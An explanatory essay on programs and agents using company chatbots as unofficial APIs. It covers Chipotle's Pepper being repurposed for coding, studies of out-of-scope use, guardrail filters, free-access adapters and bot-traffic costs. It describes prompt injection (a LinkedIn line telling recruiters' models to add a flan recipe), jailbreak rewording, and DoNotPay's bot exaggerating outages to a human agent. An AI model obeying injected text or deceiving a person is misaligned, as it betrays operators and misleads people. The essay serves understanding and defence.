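# Chatbots built for people, used as APIs by other programs: how it works and what it puts at risk

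## Chat windows, APIs and automated callers

Many companies put a chatbot on their website to answer customers' questions, look up orders or change an account. The word "chatbot" covers the whole conversational system that receives the messages, now usually built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The company that deploys the chatbot and pays for it is its operator. Operators build chatbots for people who type into a box on a web page, but other programs can enter text there too. Those programs are then using the chatbot as an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to call another, although the operator has neither documented this use nor agreed to it.

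In December 2022 Joshua Browder, chief executive of DoNotPay, which sells automated help with consumer disputes, posted a video of the company's program negotiating a Comcast internet bill. Gizmodo's *This Oddly Polite Chatbot Will Fight With Comcast Support* describes how the program opened a text chat with Comcast's chatbot, Xfinity Assistant, and eventually reached a human representative. The program sent a long complaint about outages, cited earlier consumer lawsuits against Comcast and mentioned legal action if the price didn't change. In the excerpt in Boing Boing's *Watch this AI negotiate a Comcast bill reduction* (2022), the representative asks about the service address and, after the program confirms it, offers $10 a month off the same plan. The program accepted, saving the customer, one of DoNotPay's own engineers, $120 a year.

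This was a company advertising its product, and the product was rough. The program typed a template's placeholder where the customer's email address belonged, and Browder admitted that it had exaggerated the outages, but it still got the discount.

By July 2025 a customer could do this with a web browser. Five days after the company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent (a program driven by a language model that takes actions towards a goal), a user posted a video of it running a support chat with the parcel carrier FedEx. PPC Land's *AI chatbots start talking with each other using Perplexity* rests on that one post, so it is evidence that the thing is possible and no guide to how often it works. The tools have kept coming. OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with which agents help people choose products and pay for them, as Wilson (2026) notes in *Your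 next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*

### The path of a message

A chat window is code that a web page loads into the visitor's browser. When the visitor presses Enter, the code sends the text to a server in a network request. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, traced these requests in 17 off-the-shelf chatbot plugins, which small businesses and organisations add to their sites. Fourteen of the plugins use HTTP, the web's standard request-and-response protocol, typically with a POST request, which carries data to the server. The other three use a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open and can stream the reply into the window while the model is still producing it.

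The request arrives at a back end, the software on the server's side. In plugins for the publishing system WordPress, the website's own back end passes the conversation to the model provider, using an API key that the website's owner pays for. In the commercial plugins, a plugin company sits between the website and the model provider, manages the key and charges the website a periodic fee. Either way, the chat window relies on a paid API that requires a key, but visitors can use the chat without a key or payment.

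Next the back end assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) lists its parts: a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; some context, such as the conversation so far; and the task, here the visitor's latest message. HTTP does not retain information between requests, so some part of the system has to store the earlier turns. In eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 websites, the browser stores the history and sends it back with each new message. Kaya and colleagues found that these plugins did not check whether the history was genuine, though the fault has since been fixed in the most popular one. A developer who expects requests only from the plugin's own window, which sends the history unaltered, has little reason to add such a check, but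 other senders may alter the history.

Then the model runs. Each run, called inference, costs the operator money. As Weber stresses, the model can only produce text, so doing anything else requires a tool, a function such as an order lookup or a refund. The model writes a call to the tool with the details filled in, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords and connections, executes it. The model can then run again, using the result to write an answer. Finally, the reply goes to the browser, which displays it in the chat window.

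Any software that can send the request can collect the reply. A script can compose the request itself, or an agent can operate the chat window, reading the page and typing as a visitor would. Web standards have never required that a person send the request. Nottingham's *Building Protocols with HTTP* notes that HTTP carries many APIs as well as web pages, and in December 2011 Nottingham wrote on a standards mailing list that the "user" in "user agent" need not be a person at a keyboard when the request is sent. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note from the architecture group of the web's main standards body, applies the term to both browsers and AI systems that act on websites for a person. Others want servers to be able to distinguish automated clients from people. IETF's *HTTP Agent Profile*, a draft, defines an agent as a client that sends requests without a human directly driving each interaction,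 and proposes conventions for authenticating it.

Automated callers do face obstacles. Some chatbots require an email address or a click to consent first, and the plugins differ so much in how they work that Kaya and colleagues could not write one script to test them all. They checked 200 sites individually instead. A conventional program has the same trouble at every new website. An agent that can read a page has much less trouble, because the messages themselves are in ordinary human language on every site.

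### What a chat window leaves to habit

Chat windows, web forms and phone lines are all human-facing interfaces. Their designers assume that a person is on the other end, and rely on that assumption where an API's provider has to set explicit rules. In the table, "caller" means the person, script or agent that sends the messages.

| | Typical API | Typical chat window | What people do by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
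| Who is the caller? | A key or token ties each call to an account | A login, a few personal details, or nothing | Speak for themselves |
| What may it ask? | Listed functions in fixed formats | Anything that fits in the box | Stick to the company's business |
| How often? | Up to a quota | As often as it likes, within whatever the server can bear | Type slowly, get bored, leave |
| At whose cost? | Often the caller's, by usage | The operator's | Ask a handful of questions |
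| What does the answer commit the operator to? | Whatever the documentation and contract specify | An ordinary sentence in the company's name | Read it, and query it if it looks odd |

A chatbot can easily identify a visitor who has logged in to the page, as Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) note in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a draft for internet engineers that has since expired. But a plumber's website may have no login, so its chatbot has to ask for a name, an address or an account number. An agent can supply all of these if its user has provided them. Most APIs, by contrast, require authentication and some relationship agreed beforehand. Even a login identifies only the account, not whether a person or a program is using it. destinationCRM's *Meet the New (Customer) Bot (Not) the Same as the Old Bot* describes a hypothetical agent that signs in to a banking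 app with its user's credentials and disputes a card charge without the bank knowing that it is dealing with a program.

The limits on requests are even looser. An API rejects a call that doesn't match one of its functions, but a text box accepts any sentence. Someone who opens the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle asks about burritos because that is why they came. The operator can write limits into the system prompt, but the model has to interpret them again for each message. The system prompts that Kaya and colleagues collected range from minimal guidance to strict instructions.

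It is easy to overlook how often a program might repeat a request, because people usually stop after a few refusals without being told to. Smart Customer Service's *Companies Need to Set AI Agent Interaction Policies and Procedures* describes a hypothetical voice bot that phones a company to cancel a service. The company refuses because it takes cancellations only from the customer directly. The bot calls back, gets the same answer, and then calls 247 more times. To the company, this looks the same as a denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests that crowds out everyone else. A real program could do the same if it had a goal and no rule for giving up.

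The evidence on cost is stronger. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites in September 2024 and found that 162 displayed a chatbot, 37 of which did not work. Thirteen of those failed because the site had used up its OpenAI quota. The researchers do not blame automated callers for this, and small owners forgetting to top up their accounts would be enough to explain it. Still, these operators had so little spare quota that they ran out before any agent arrived, and an exhausted quota shuts the chatbot for every visitor.

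The absence of a person may matter most when a chatbot is about to take an action that changes something, such as making a booking. Rosenberg and Jennings want ordinary code, outside the language model, to show the user the exact details of any such action and wait for confirmation. They consider this a complete guarantee that the system does what the user wants, but it works only if the user checks the details. If an agent presses "confirm" on its user's behalf, the code accepts the confirmation even though no person has checked anything.

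### Which uses count

A chatbot that an operator deployed for people is used as an API when a program sends it plain-language messages and uses the replies to carry on with a task of its own. This use need not be hostile. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* describes a planned agent that would pursue refunds and complaints for consumers. The agent is expected to start with "one-sided" interactions, which use the email, chat and phone channels that companies already run for people. In a "two-sided" interaction, the company provides an agent channel, which is an interface made for agents. Several groups are now writing protocols for these channels.

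The definition excludes scraping, because a scraper copies what a page already displays, while a chatbot composes a new answer to each message at the operator's expense and may trigger a tool. It also excludes programs that use a model through a paid developer API, because the provider offers programs access at a set price. In the Comcast exchange, DoNotPay's program used both a paid developer API, OpenAI's GPT-3, and a chat that Comcast had built for its subscribers.

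That exchange also involved a third kind of case, in which a bot deceives a person. Once a human representative took over from Xfinity Assistant, the exaggerated claims about outages were directed at a person, and the remedies for that are older and different. The FedEx customer also described the agent talking to a "live agent", so neither demonstration was purely a conversation between programs. The best-known conversation of that kind took place more than fifty years ago.

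### From PARRY to language as an interface

On 18 September 1972, two programs talked to each other over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. PARRY, by Kenneth Colby, simulated a paranoid patient and ran at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. DOCTOR imitated a psychotherapist and ran at the research company BBN. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) contains the transcript and is number 439 in the network's series of technical memos.

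DOCTOR opened with its standard instructions, asking the patient to describe the problem and end each input with a full stop or a question mark. It then turned PARRY's statements back into questions or, when it couldn't, said "Please go on." PARRY complained about crooked bookmakers and said "I went to the races" six times. Two people would have given up or changed course, but the programs continued until PARRY said goodbye, and DOCTOR then asked for $399.29. Neither could detect that the other was a program, but the exchange could continue anyway because each replied to whatever line it received.

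*PARRY Parries Again* (Shrager, 2026) corrects the common claim that this DOCTOR was Joseph Weizenbaum's original ELIZA. It was a descendant of a rewrite by Bernie Cosell. In April 2026 Lars Brinkhoff, who revives the operating systems of 1970s computers, got PARRY running again. Rupert Lane, who had helped to restore the original ELIZA, then did the same and connected the two programs by copying and pasting each line from one to the other, so a person replaced the network connection without making any difference to either program.

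PARRY and DOCTOR could talk to each other but could not carry out tasks for each other. The idea that conversation might replace the programming interface emerged in the mid-2010s, when bots for scheduling meetings and ordering lunch spread through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. Continuations' *The Great Bot Rush of 2015-16* called natural language "the general purpose 'API' for humans" and suggested it might become the same for software, with people doing the talking.

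In *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, a Communications of the ACM column written decades later, Cerf considers whether programs should talk to each other this way. Cerf sees the appeal of letting models that can converse with people converse with one another, but worries about ambiguity. People often misunderstand each other, and someone who asks for a glass of water may get a flyswatter. Cerf would prefer a controlled vocabulary and a way for agents to confirm what they mean. An API's fixed formats provide much of that precision, which a chat window gives up so that anyone can use it.

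### Prompt injection

Plain language has a second weakness as an interface, specific to language models. Instructions reach the model as text in the same prompt as the material it is meant to process, and the model may confuse the two. Prompt injection is text supplied as material that the model follows as an instruction.

In one harmless example, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a flan recipe in its message. A recruiter's email then arrived with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe, according to NDTV's *Job Seeker Cameron Mattis Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick*. The model should have treated the profile only as information about a candidate, but it followed one sentence as an instruction. When asked whether the post was satire, Mattis replied that the recruiter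 had admitted it, according to Daily Dot. The trick was still working in May 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reported on a software developer whose profile got recruiters' bots to write in mock Old English and use the address "My Lord".

Security specialists call the flan case indirect prompt injection, because the instruction sat in a document that the model fetched. In direct prompt injection, the caller types the instruction into the conversation. It isn't always clear what counts as direct, because the definition that Kaya and colleagues take from the security foundation OWASP covers any user input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways. That could include a visitor asking a shop's chatbot for help with homework. When an agent talks to a chatbot, each side's model reads what the other side wrote, so an injected instruction can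 travel in either direction.

Model providers try to restore the missing separation by training their models to give the operator's system prompt the most authority and to trust callers' messages and fetched text less. This helps only if the operator's software labels each piece of text correctly, and seven of the 17 plugins pasted website content into the prompt under the system label. To see how much of that content came from strangers, Kaya and colleagues looked at 100 online shops with working chatbots and asked the chatbots of the 36 that displayed customer reviews about particular complaints. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews. The researchers planted no text themselves, so the test shows that strangers' text was already reaching the model at those 13 shops, but not whether an attack would have worked.

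## Why a customer-service chatbot will do unrelated work

A caller can often get a chatbot to do work its operator never intended just by asking, without prompt injection. A chatbot's scope is the set of tasks its operator means it to perform. For a restaurant, these might be taking orders, giving opening hours and dealing with complaints. The model behind the chatbot can perform far more tasks, and the operator gets all of them, including those it doesn't want.

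Ordinary software has only the functions its developers wrote, so a program built to look up and cancel orders can't write a poem. A language model already has such abilities when an operator starts using it, and the operator has to restrict the ones it doesn't want. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the developer's job from building capabilities to restricting them.

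They also define this formally. Let M be the model, C the constraints that the developer adds (such as a system prompt) and T the set of intended tasks. For an input a and a task t, P_M((a, t) | C) is the probability that the model completes t when it receives a under constraints C. Ideally, this probability is above zero for tasks in T and close to zero for every task outside T, whatever the input.

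It is hard to make a chatbot decline unrelated work whatever the input, because a system prompt changes which answers are likely without changing the model itself. A model that could reverse a linked list, a standard programming exercise, before the operator wrote "only discuss our menu" can still do it afterwards. The operator is relying on the model to decline every time, but can test only a few of the possible messages in advance.

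### Pepper and Chipotlai Max

Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, launched on Facebook Messenger in June 2020 to take orders, according to Marketing Dive. It asked for the customer's location, found the nearest restaurant and went through the order step by step. Chipotle (2022) called it a "concierge chat bot". According to company wording quoted by Daily Dot, customers could pick from a list of frequent questions or ask their own.

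In March 2026, people discovered that Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service chatbot, would answer coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a LinkedIn post that showed it doing so. Nishant Hooda, who shared the post, runs Docket, which sells tools for testing customer-service bots. By 24 March, according to the article, Chipotle had stopped customers from using Pepper for irrelevant conversations.

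Then a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server and built a connection that other programs could use without an API key. Soltan called this "free inference via fast food", according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, added the connection to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, so that programmers could use Pepper from inside it. He gave the result Chipotle's colours and named it Chipotlai Max. The project was on the front page of the forum Hacker News on 2 June, according to Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* (2026). Dezendorf told Gizmodo that it "started as a joke". Chipotle soon changed its system so that the connection no longer worked.

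If Chipotle had blocked irrelevant conversations by 24 March, a coding tool built on Pepper should not have worked in June. Yet on 5 June Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quoted the project's own page, which described Pepper as "still live". Perhaps the March fix caught only some off-topic requests, or perhaps the page's claim was exaggerated. Neither CX Foundation nor Gizmodo quotes Chipotle on whether the viral screenshots were genuine, and neither describes a reporter trying the trick. The evidence that the screenshots were genuine is indirect but fairly good, because both outlets report that Chipotle changed the chatbot, and two developers built on it.

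Sources also differ on which model Pepper ran. Gizmodo and the project page both name Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and the page adds "not Claude, not GPT". CX Foundation describes the case as a company putting a large language model, trained on internet text, into a branded setting. Both accounts could be right. Writing new Python on request takes a language model of some kind, so Amelia may have been the platform for a model that neither account identifies.

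CX Foundation reports that users were getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do the same sort of thing as Pepper that month. In 2024 a customer of the parcel firm DPD who couldn't easily reach a human got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. DPD blamed a faulty system update. People post these exchanges because they are funny and rarely post refusals, so the examples don't show how often chatbots agree to unrelated requests.

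### How often applications stray

Zhang and colleagues tested this more systematically in work presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They took the 50 most popular applications on each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPT store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and the independent platform Poe. After removals, 199 were left to test. Developers make these applications largely by writing a prompt for a model that the platform supplies.

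The researchers sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as education or news, and gave each application tasks from the other categories. Some tasks were the sample questions that applications display to new users. GPT-4o wrote others to fall outside an application's purpose, and ten were general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. A language model judged whether each reply completed the task. Human volunteers checked 300 of its judgments and agreed with 283.

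Zhang and colleagues call it a "capability upgrade" when an application performs tasks outside its intended scope while the model's own safety rules still hold. They counted an application as affected only if it completed tasks from at least 15 categories, and 144 of the 199 applications (72%) did. The share ranged from 27 of 49 on AgentBuilder to 49 of 50 in the GPT store.

The paper's abstract leads with a higher figure, 89%. That is the share of applications that completed at least one malicious task, usually after the researchers had reworded it to get past the model's safety rules. The paper's term for this is "capability jailbreak". CX Foundation describes the Pepper episode as jailbreaking too, but a request for Python breaks no safety rule, so the 72% is the more relevant number. (A third term, "capability downgrade", covers inputs that make an application fail at its proper job,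 such as a CV worded to fool a screening tool.)

The 72% figure may not apply to a shop or a bank, because the sample came entirely from public marketplaces and included no internal company tools. Zhang and colleagues argue that anything built the same way faces similar risks, and Pepper suggests they are right about the kind of failure. The rate is less certain because they inferred each application's purpose from its public description and couldn't contact the developers. They would therefore count a study helper as affected even if its developer meant it to be good at everything.

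Some customer-service chatbots do unrelated work because their developers never set limits. Of 11,176 prompts that developers had made public on AgentBuilder, 43% contained no constraints. Researchers tested the effect of constraints by building pairs of applications, one with an unrestricted prompt and one with explicit limits. The limits reduced the number of out-of-scope task types that an application would perform by about 5% to 80%, depending on the platform and the model. The largest reduction was on AgentBuilder, from 15 of 21 task types to 3.

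### Ways of enforcing a scope

The cheapest way for an operator to keep a chatbot on task is to write a better system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models follow such prompts. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments, and spelled out what each should and shouldn't do, with examples of proper refusals. Then they asked three kinds of question: ones within the assistant's job, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised as the assistant's business. One disguised question presented a fractions problem as part of a "compliance audit" of a customer's transaction.

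| Model (English questions) | Proper questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them followed their instructions well, so a system prompt can work. But an operator that chose Claude 3.5 Haiku to save money would have had a chatbot that answered nearly every unrelated question, and one that chose GPT-4o mini would have had a chatbot that refused a third of the relevant ones. Even models with high scores can fail. With further rewording, which they did not publish, Lei and colleagues got leading models to answer an out-of-scope coding question.

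Once a chatbot has accepted one unrelated question, it can also become less likely to refuse others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of unrelated questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had accepted one disguised question.

Operators can repeat the instruction. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt before answering. With Llama 3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of proper ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, refusals rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of proper questions fell from 97% to 57%. An operator that checked only the refusals of disguised questions would miss this drop.

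Another option is to put a separate filter in front of the model. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one in a project at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Their filter is a small classifier that reads the system prompt together with the caller's message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. A new chatbot has no real conversations to train the filter on, so they had GPT-4o generate system prompts, along with on-topic and off-topic messages to go with them.

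On about 17,000 invented examples, the best version of the filter caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. It took about 0.03 seconds per message. GPT-4o with instructions and no filter caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. A cruder filter that only measured how close each message was in meaning to the system prompt caught 42%.

These figures make the filter look more precise than it would be in a shop, because Chua and colleagues balanced their data between on-topic and off-topic messages, while most people who write to a shop have a question about it. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are off-topic and the error rates stay the same. The best filter would stop 99 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag about 1% of the other 9,900, or about 99 messages. Half of the people it turned away would therefore be customers with a proper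 question. GPT-4o with instructions alone would refuse about 600 customers while stopping 97 off-topic requests.

Real messages may also be harder to sort than invented ones. Chua and colleagues tested their best filter on three existing collections of harmful requests. All the requests should have counted as off-topic for a specialised chatbot, but the filter caught between 74% and 83% of them.

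A smaller model offers less to misuse, because someone looking for free programming help has less reason to use a chatbot that programs badly. But a small model isn't better at declining unrelated requests. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, one of the smallest models that Lei and colleagues tested, refused 19% of the unrelated questions and 1% of the disguised ones, and it accepted only 82% of the proper ones. The operator would save money on each answer but give its own customers worse service.

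Chatbots with fixed dialogue flows behave most like ordinary software. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 27 of the 199 applications did not complete the general questions, and these rarely did anything else outside their category. One was an IQ test that took every user through the same ten questions. Another responded only to messages about driving holidays, but that kind of check depends on the language model to enforce it, and some applications that had one still performed unrelated tasks. The fixed flow resisted unrelated requests better because the user's text could not take the conversation outside the set questions.

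Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, gives similar advice in the CX Foundation article: "Enforce scope at the product level, not just in the prompt." Pepper's original ordering routine was partly a rigid flow of this kind. The drawback is that, as with an automated phone menu, none of the options may fit what the customer needs. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many customers a rigid flow fails, which an operator would want to know before going back to one.

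Operators can also cap the length of each answer. longform.social's *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) mentions this among the defences under discussion. A cap limits the cost of each answer, but it applies equally to every subject. A short Python function fits in the space needed to explain a refund policy, and a customer with a complicated delivery problem may need a longer answer than either.

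### A recipe at the grocer's

All these methods assume that the operator knows which requests are in scope. A customer might paste an American recipe into a grocer's chatbot and ask it to convert the cups to grams and scale the recipe from four people to ten. Chua and colleagues define an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. By that definition, the request is off-topic if the grocer's prompt mentions only orders, deliveries and opening hours, but on-topic if the prompt mentions helping customers plan meals. The grocer probably never considered recipes when writing the prompt, but would probably want the chatbot to answer, because the customer is about to buy ingredients.

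The recipe request also resembles the disguised questions in *OffTopicEval*, since both are arithmetic in the vocabulary of the business. The customer wants to make dinner, whereas the researchers wanted to see whether the chatbot would do a sum. That purpose may not be clear from the message. An agent could be shopping for someone's dinner or using the grocer's chatbot as a free calculator, and it might send identical text in either case.

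Follow-up questions are even harder to filter, because a message like "And in ounces?" has no topic by itself. The Singapore filter compares a message with the system prompt, and Chua and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the complications they had yet to address.

Because the filter produces a probability, one sensible response is for the operator to choose the threshold at which the chatbot refuses a request. A grocer's chatbot could answer doubtful questions about food and refuse only clearly unrelated requests, such as one for a Python program. The grocer might set a stricter threshold for a chatbot that can change an order or issue a refund, where a mistake does more harm than an unnecessary answer.

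### Leaving some of it alone

The longform.social piece suggests that a company's best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and serve its customers well. CX Foundation calls the harm to Chipotle a minor embarrassment, though it also warns that the company risked a large bill for AI usage. It considers an incident serious when it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Chua and colleagues argue that even an innocent off-topic question can create a compliance problem, for example if a chatbot gives medical or legal advice that its operator never meant to offer.

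There is a strong case for letting the chatbot answer harmless unrelated questions, and the filter's error rates support it. In the example of 10,000 messages, the shop would turn away 99 customers to avoid paying for 99 answers to unrelated questions, which few shopkeepers would accept.

But the example assumes that only one message in a hundred is off-topic, which is reasonable when people are typing the messages. Someone who gets a burrito chatbot to reverse a linked list will usually stop soon after. A coding tool such as Chipotlai Max can keep sending requests for as long as its user has code to write, and if enough people install it, off-topic messages could outnumber those from customers. If half of all messages were off-topic, then out of every 10,000 messages the same filter would stop 4,950 off-topic ones and turn away about 50 customers.

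## Turning free chat access into a model API

Chipotlai Max could write code with a burrito chatbot because it included an adapter, software that lets other programs use a chat service as if it were a standard model API. An adapter takes the chat access that an operator gives its visitors and offers it to any program that can send a request. This doesn't require a stolen password or prompt injection.

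Callers using repackaged access can exceed their entitlement even when every message is harmless. Entitlement covers who may use an operator's free inference, through which channel and how much, while scope covers the kind of task. A customer who types a Python question into Pepper's chat window is outside the scope but is using the channel Chipotle provided. If a program asks 50,000 questions about burritos, it stays within the scope but uses far more inference than any customer would. AI companies usually state the entitlement for their own free chat products, such as a monthly allowance per account. A restaurant may never have considered it, because people ordering lunch don't come near any limit.

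### How an adapter works

Most programs that use language models send requests in one of a few standard formats, but each chat service has its own. An adapter translates requests into the service's format and replies back into the standard one. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how hundreds of projects do this.

The adapter first accepts a standard request, such as one from a coding tool. It may ask for a key, but the adapter's operator issues that key and the chat service doesn't use it. The adapter then opens a session with the chat service, either as an anonymous visitor or with the saved login of a registered account. Next it rewrites the conversation. A standard request carries the whole history as a list of messages, while a chat service may expect a different format, so half of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced rebuild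 the history into a prompt the service accepts. The adapter submits the prompt, collects the reply and converts it into the format the coding tool expects. If the reply arrives in fragments, the adapter can join them into one answer.

Coding tools also need the model to call functions that open files or run tests, and a chat window may have no way to return those calls. Some adapters find calls that the model has written as ordinary text and convert them into structured ones, so a coding agent can use the chatbot as its model.

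All this hides the real users from the operator. Several people can send requests through an adapter that uses one account, and the chat service will count every request against that account's allowance. An adapter can also use several accounts. Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon, gives free users 50 credits a month, so an adapter with 20 accounts would have 1,000. Every request would still come from a valid account within its allowance.

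### Counting the adapters

Hou and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, set out to measure how widespread this is. They call the practice "LLM service freeloading" and give it a formal test:

LSF(E) ⇔ FreeAccess(E, P, c) ∧ Expose(E, a) ∧ Repackage(E, P, c, a)

A project turns free chat access into a model API if it gets free inference through a chat service's web page or app and offers other programs a new API that passes their requests to the service and returns its answers. A project that reaches the service only through a paid subscription or a developer API does not count.

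The researchers began with 100 candidates they found by hand on GitHub, through Google and on two forums. They judged that 76 met the test. Two of them independently classified 70 of the candidates and agreed on nearly all (Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.919).

They then ran 24 GitHub searches, which returned 5,181 distinct repositories, and set aside 149 that contained only lists or tutorials. An automated scan of the remaining 5,032 found 1,216 that offered an API in one of three common formats. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, traced each request through the code to see whether it reached a model and the answer came back, which left 767. The researchers then checked each chat service's documentation to confirm that the access was free, which left 510.

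People reviewed all 510 and rejected three. They also checked 100 of the repositories the process had excluded and found two that belonged in the study. If that rate held for all 4,522 exclusions, the process missed about 90 projects, though a sample of 100 allows only a rough estimate. After adding the hand-picked set and removing duplicates, Hou and colleagues had 513 projects. These contained 1,588 paths, or routes through the code from an incoming request to a chat service and back. The paths led to 64 services.

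Of the 513 projects, 477 (93.0%) dated from 2026, and 253 appeared between August and October. Some of this growth is copying. 1,828 saved code changes appeared in two or more projects, and one project consisted of another's entire history plus 18 more changes. A search in late 2026 would also miss older projects that had been deleted, so the 93% probably exaggerates how sudden the growth was. Still, the number of new projects per month rose from 41 in July to 84 in October.

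In 1,322 of the paths (83.2%), the adapter composes the network request itself and sends it straight to the chat service's server, without loading the web page. Another 228 paths work through a browser, and 38 go through the service's own desktop or command-line program. A limit that an operator enforces only in the web page, such as a maximum message length, therefore doesn't restrict most adapters.

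On 304 paths (19.1%), the adapter's code can choose between accounts or rotate through them, though someone who installs the project may set it up with only one. In April 2026, the maintainer of one adapter for DeepSeek's free chat complained that people were registering accounts in bulk and using the project to relay other people's requests.

The study counts each project once, whether it is a hobbyist's abandoned experiment or a busy resale business, and does not measure how many requests the projects send or what they cost anyone. Half of the projects had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month they were created, 110 had no further changes in that time.

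Most of the 64 services are AI companies' own chat products and coding assistants. About half of the projects (264) used the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT web chat. Pepper is the only restaurant chatbot among the services. People who want free inference have mostly gone to companies that give away a good model, which are a more attractive source than a shop with a mediocre chatbot.

### The cost of an attack

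Vercel, a web hosting company, has described an attack on a chatbot that answers questions about its technical documentation. The chatbot ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On 12 April 2026 its traffic rose to about ten times the normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute, a rate that would have cost over $10,000 a day. The requests came through residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections, so limiting requests from each address had little effect.

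At 1,300 requests a minute, a full day would bring 1,872,000 requests, so $10,000 works out to about half a cent per request. Vercel counted "hundreds of thousands" of bot requests over two days. At that price, 200,000 requests would cost about $1,100 and 900,000 about $4,800. The peak can't have lasted long, since 300,000 requests at 1,300 a minute take less than four hours. The company's software also blocked some requests before they reached the model, so the real bill was even smaller.

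Vercel charges about $2 for a million ordinary web requests, while one prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2, which it calls "a million times more expensive". Most customer-service questions cost closer to half a cent than to $2. In Vercel's own incident, the answer cost roughly 2,700 times as much as the web request that carried it, which is why a volume of traffic that would hardly matter to an ordinary web page matters to a chatbot.

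Smaller losses can also hurt a small operator. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI product for product managers, without outside investors or co-founders. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) reports losing tens of thousands of dollars over a year. People farmed free trials, resold promotional codes and built relays that gave others access to the product. Vo eventually stopped offering free trials, even to honest customers.

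### Checking every request

An operator can check whether a caller is a person when the conversation starts or each time a message arrives. Vercel argues for checking every message on economic grounds. Let b be an attacker's cost to pass one check, n the number of answers received per check, and v the value of one answer to the attacker. The attack is profitable when b/n is less than v.

Suppose getting past a check costs an attacker one cent and each answer is worth half a cent. If the operator checks only at the start of a session, and the session yields 10,000 answers, the attacker spends a ten-thousandth of a cent per answer. If the operator checks every request, the attacker spends one cent per answer and loses half a cent each time.

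Adapters weaken the session check further. Users log in to the adapter, and the chatbot receives only the session the adapter opened, so one successful check can give many people access.

Checking every request protects a cheap support chatbot better than an expensive coding agent. Vercel says resellers can make a good margin by charging 5% to 10% of the list price. An answer with a list price of half a cent would then bring in at most a twentieth of a cent, so a check that costs one cent to pass would stop the trade. An answer with a list price of $2 could bring in 20 cents, leaving plenty of profit after the same check. Vercel also says that defeating a check on every call isn't worthwhile "even at high inference prices", but the formula supports this only if the check also becomes harder to pass.

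A second case gives some evidence that checking for bots only at sign-up isn't enough. Nous Research, an AI lab, made its Hermes model free for a week with only that protection, and scripts used thousands of fake accounts to flood the chat with prompts for generating data. According to Vercel's *How Nous Research used BotID to block automated abuse at scale*, Nous added checks at sign-up and sign-in before it offered free access again, and had the chat window repeat them periodically. As a compromise between checking once and checking every message, the server ran the model only for callers who had passed a check recently.

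When Nous reopened the free tier, another wave of scripts arrived and raised traffic by 3,000% at its peak. They received no answers and stopped after two hours. Some of the software fingerprints that had passed as human at sign-in were later among those the chat blocked most often, so repeating the check caught callers that the first had missed. But five or six internet addresses produced most of the load, so a simple limit on requests per address might have stopped much of this attack, although it would have done little at Vercel in April.

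Vercel sells BotID, the detection product in both stories. Neither story says how many real visitors BotID turned away or how many bots it missed. The case for frequent checks rests on the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on whose product is used.

### Relays and their customers

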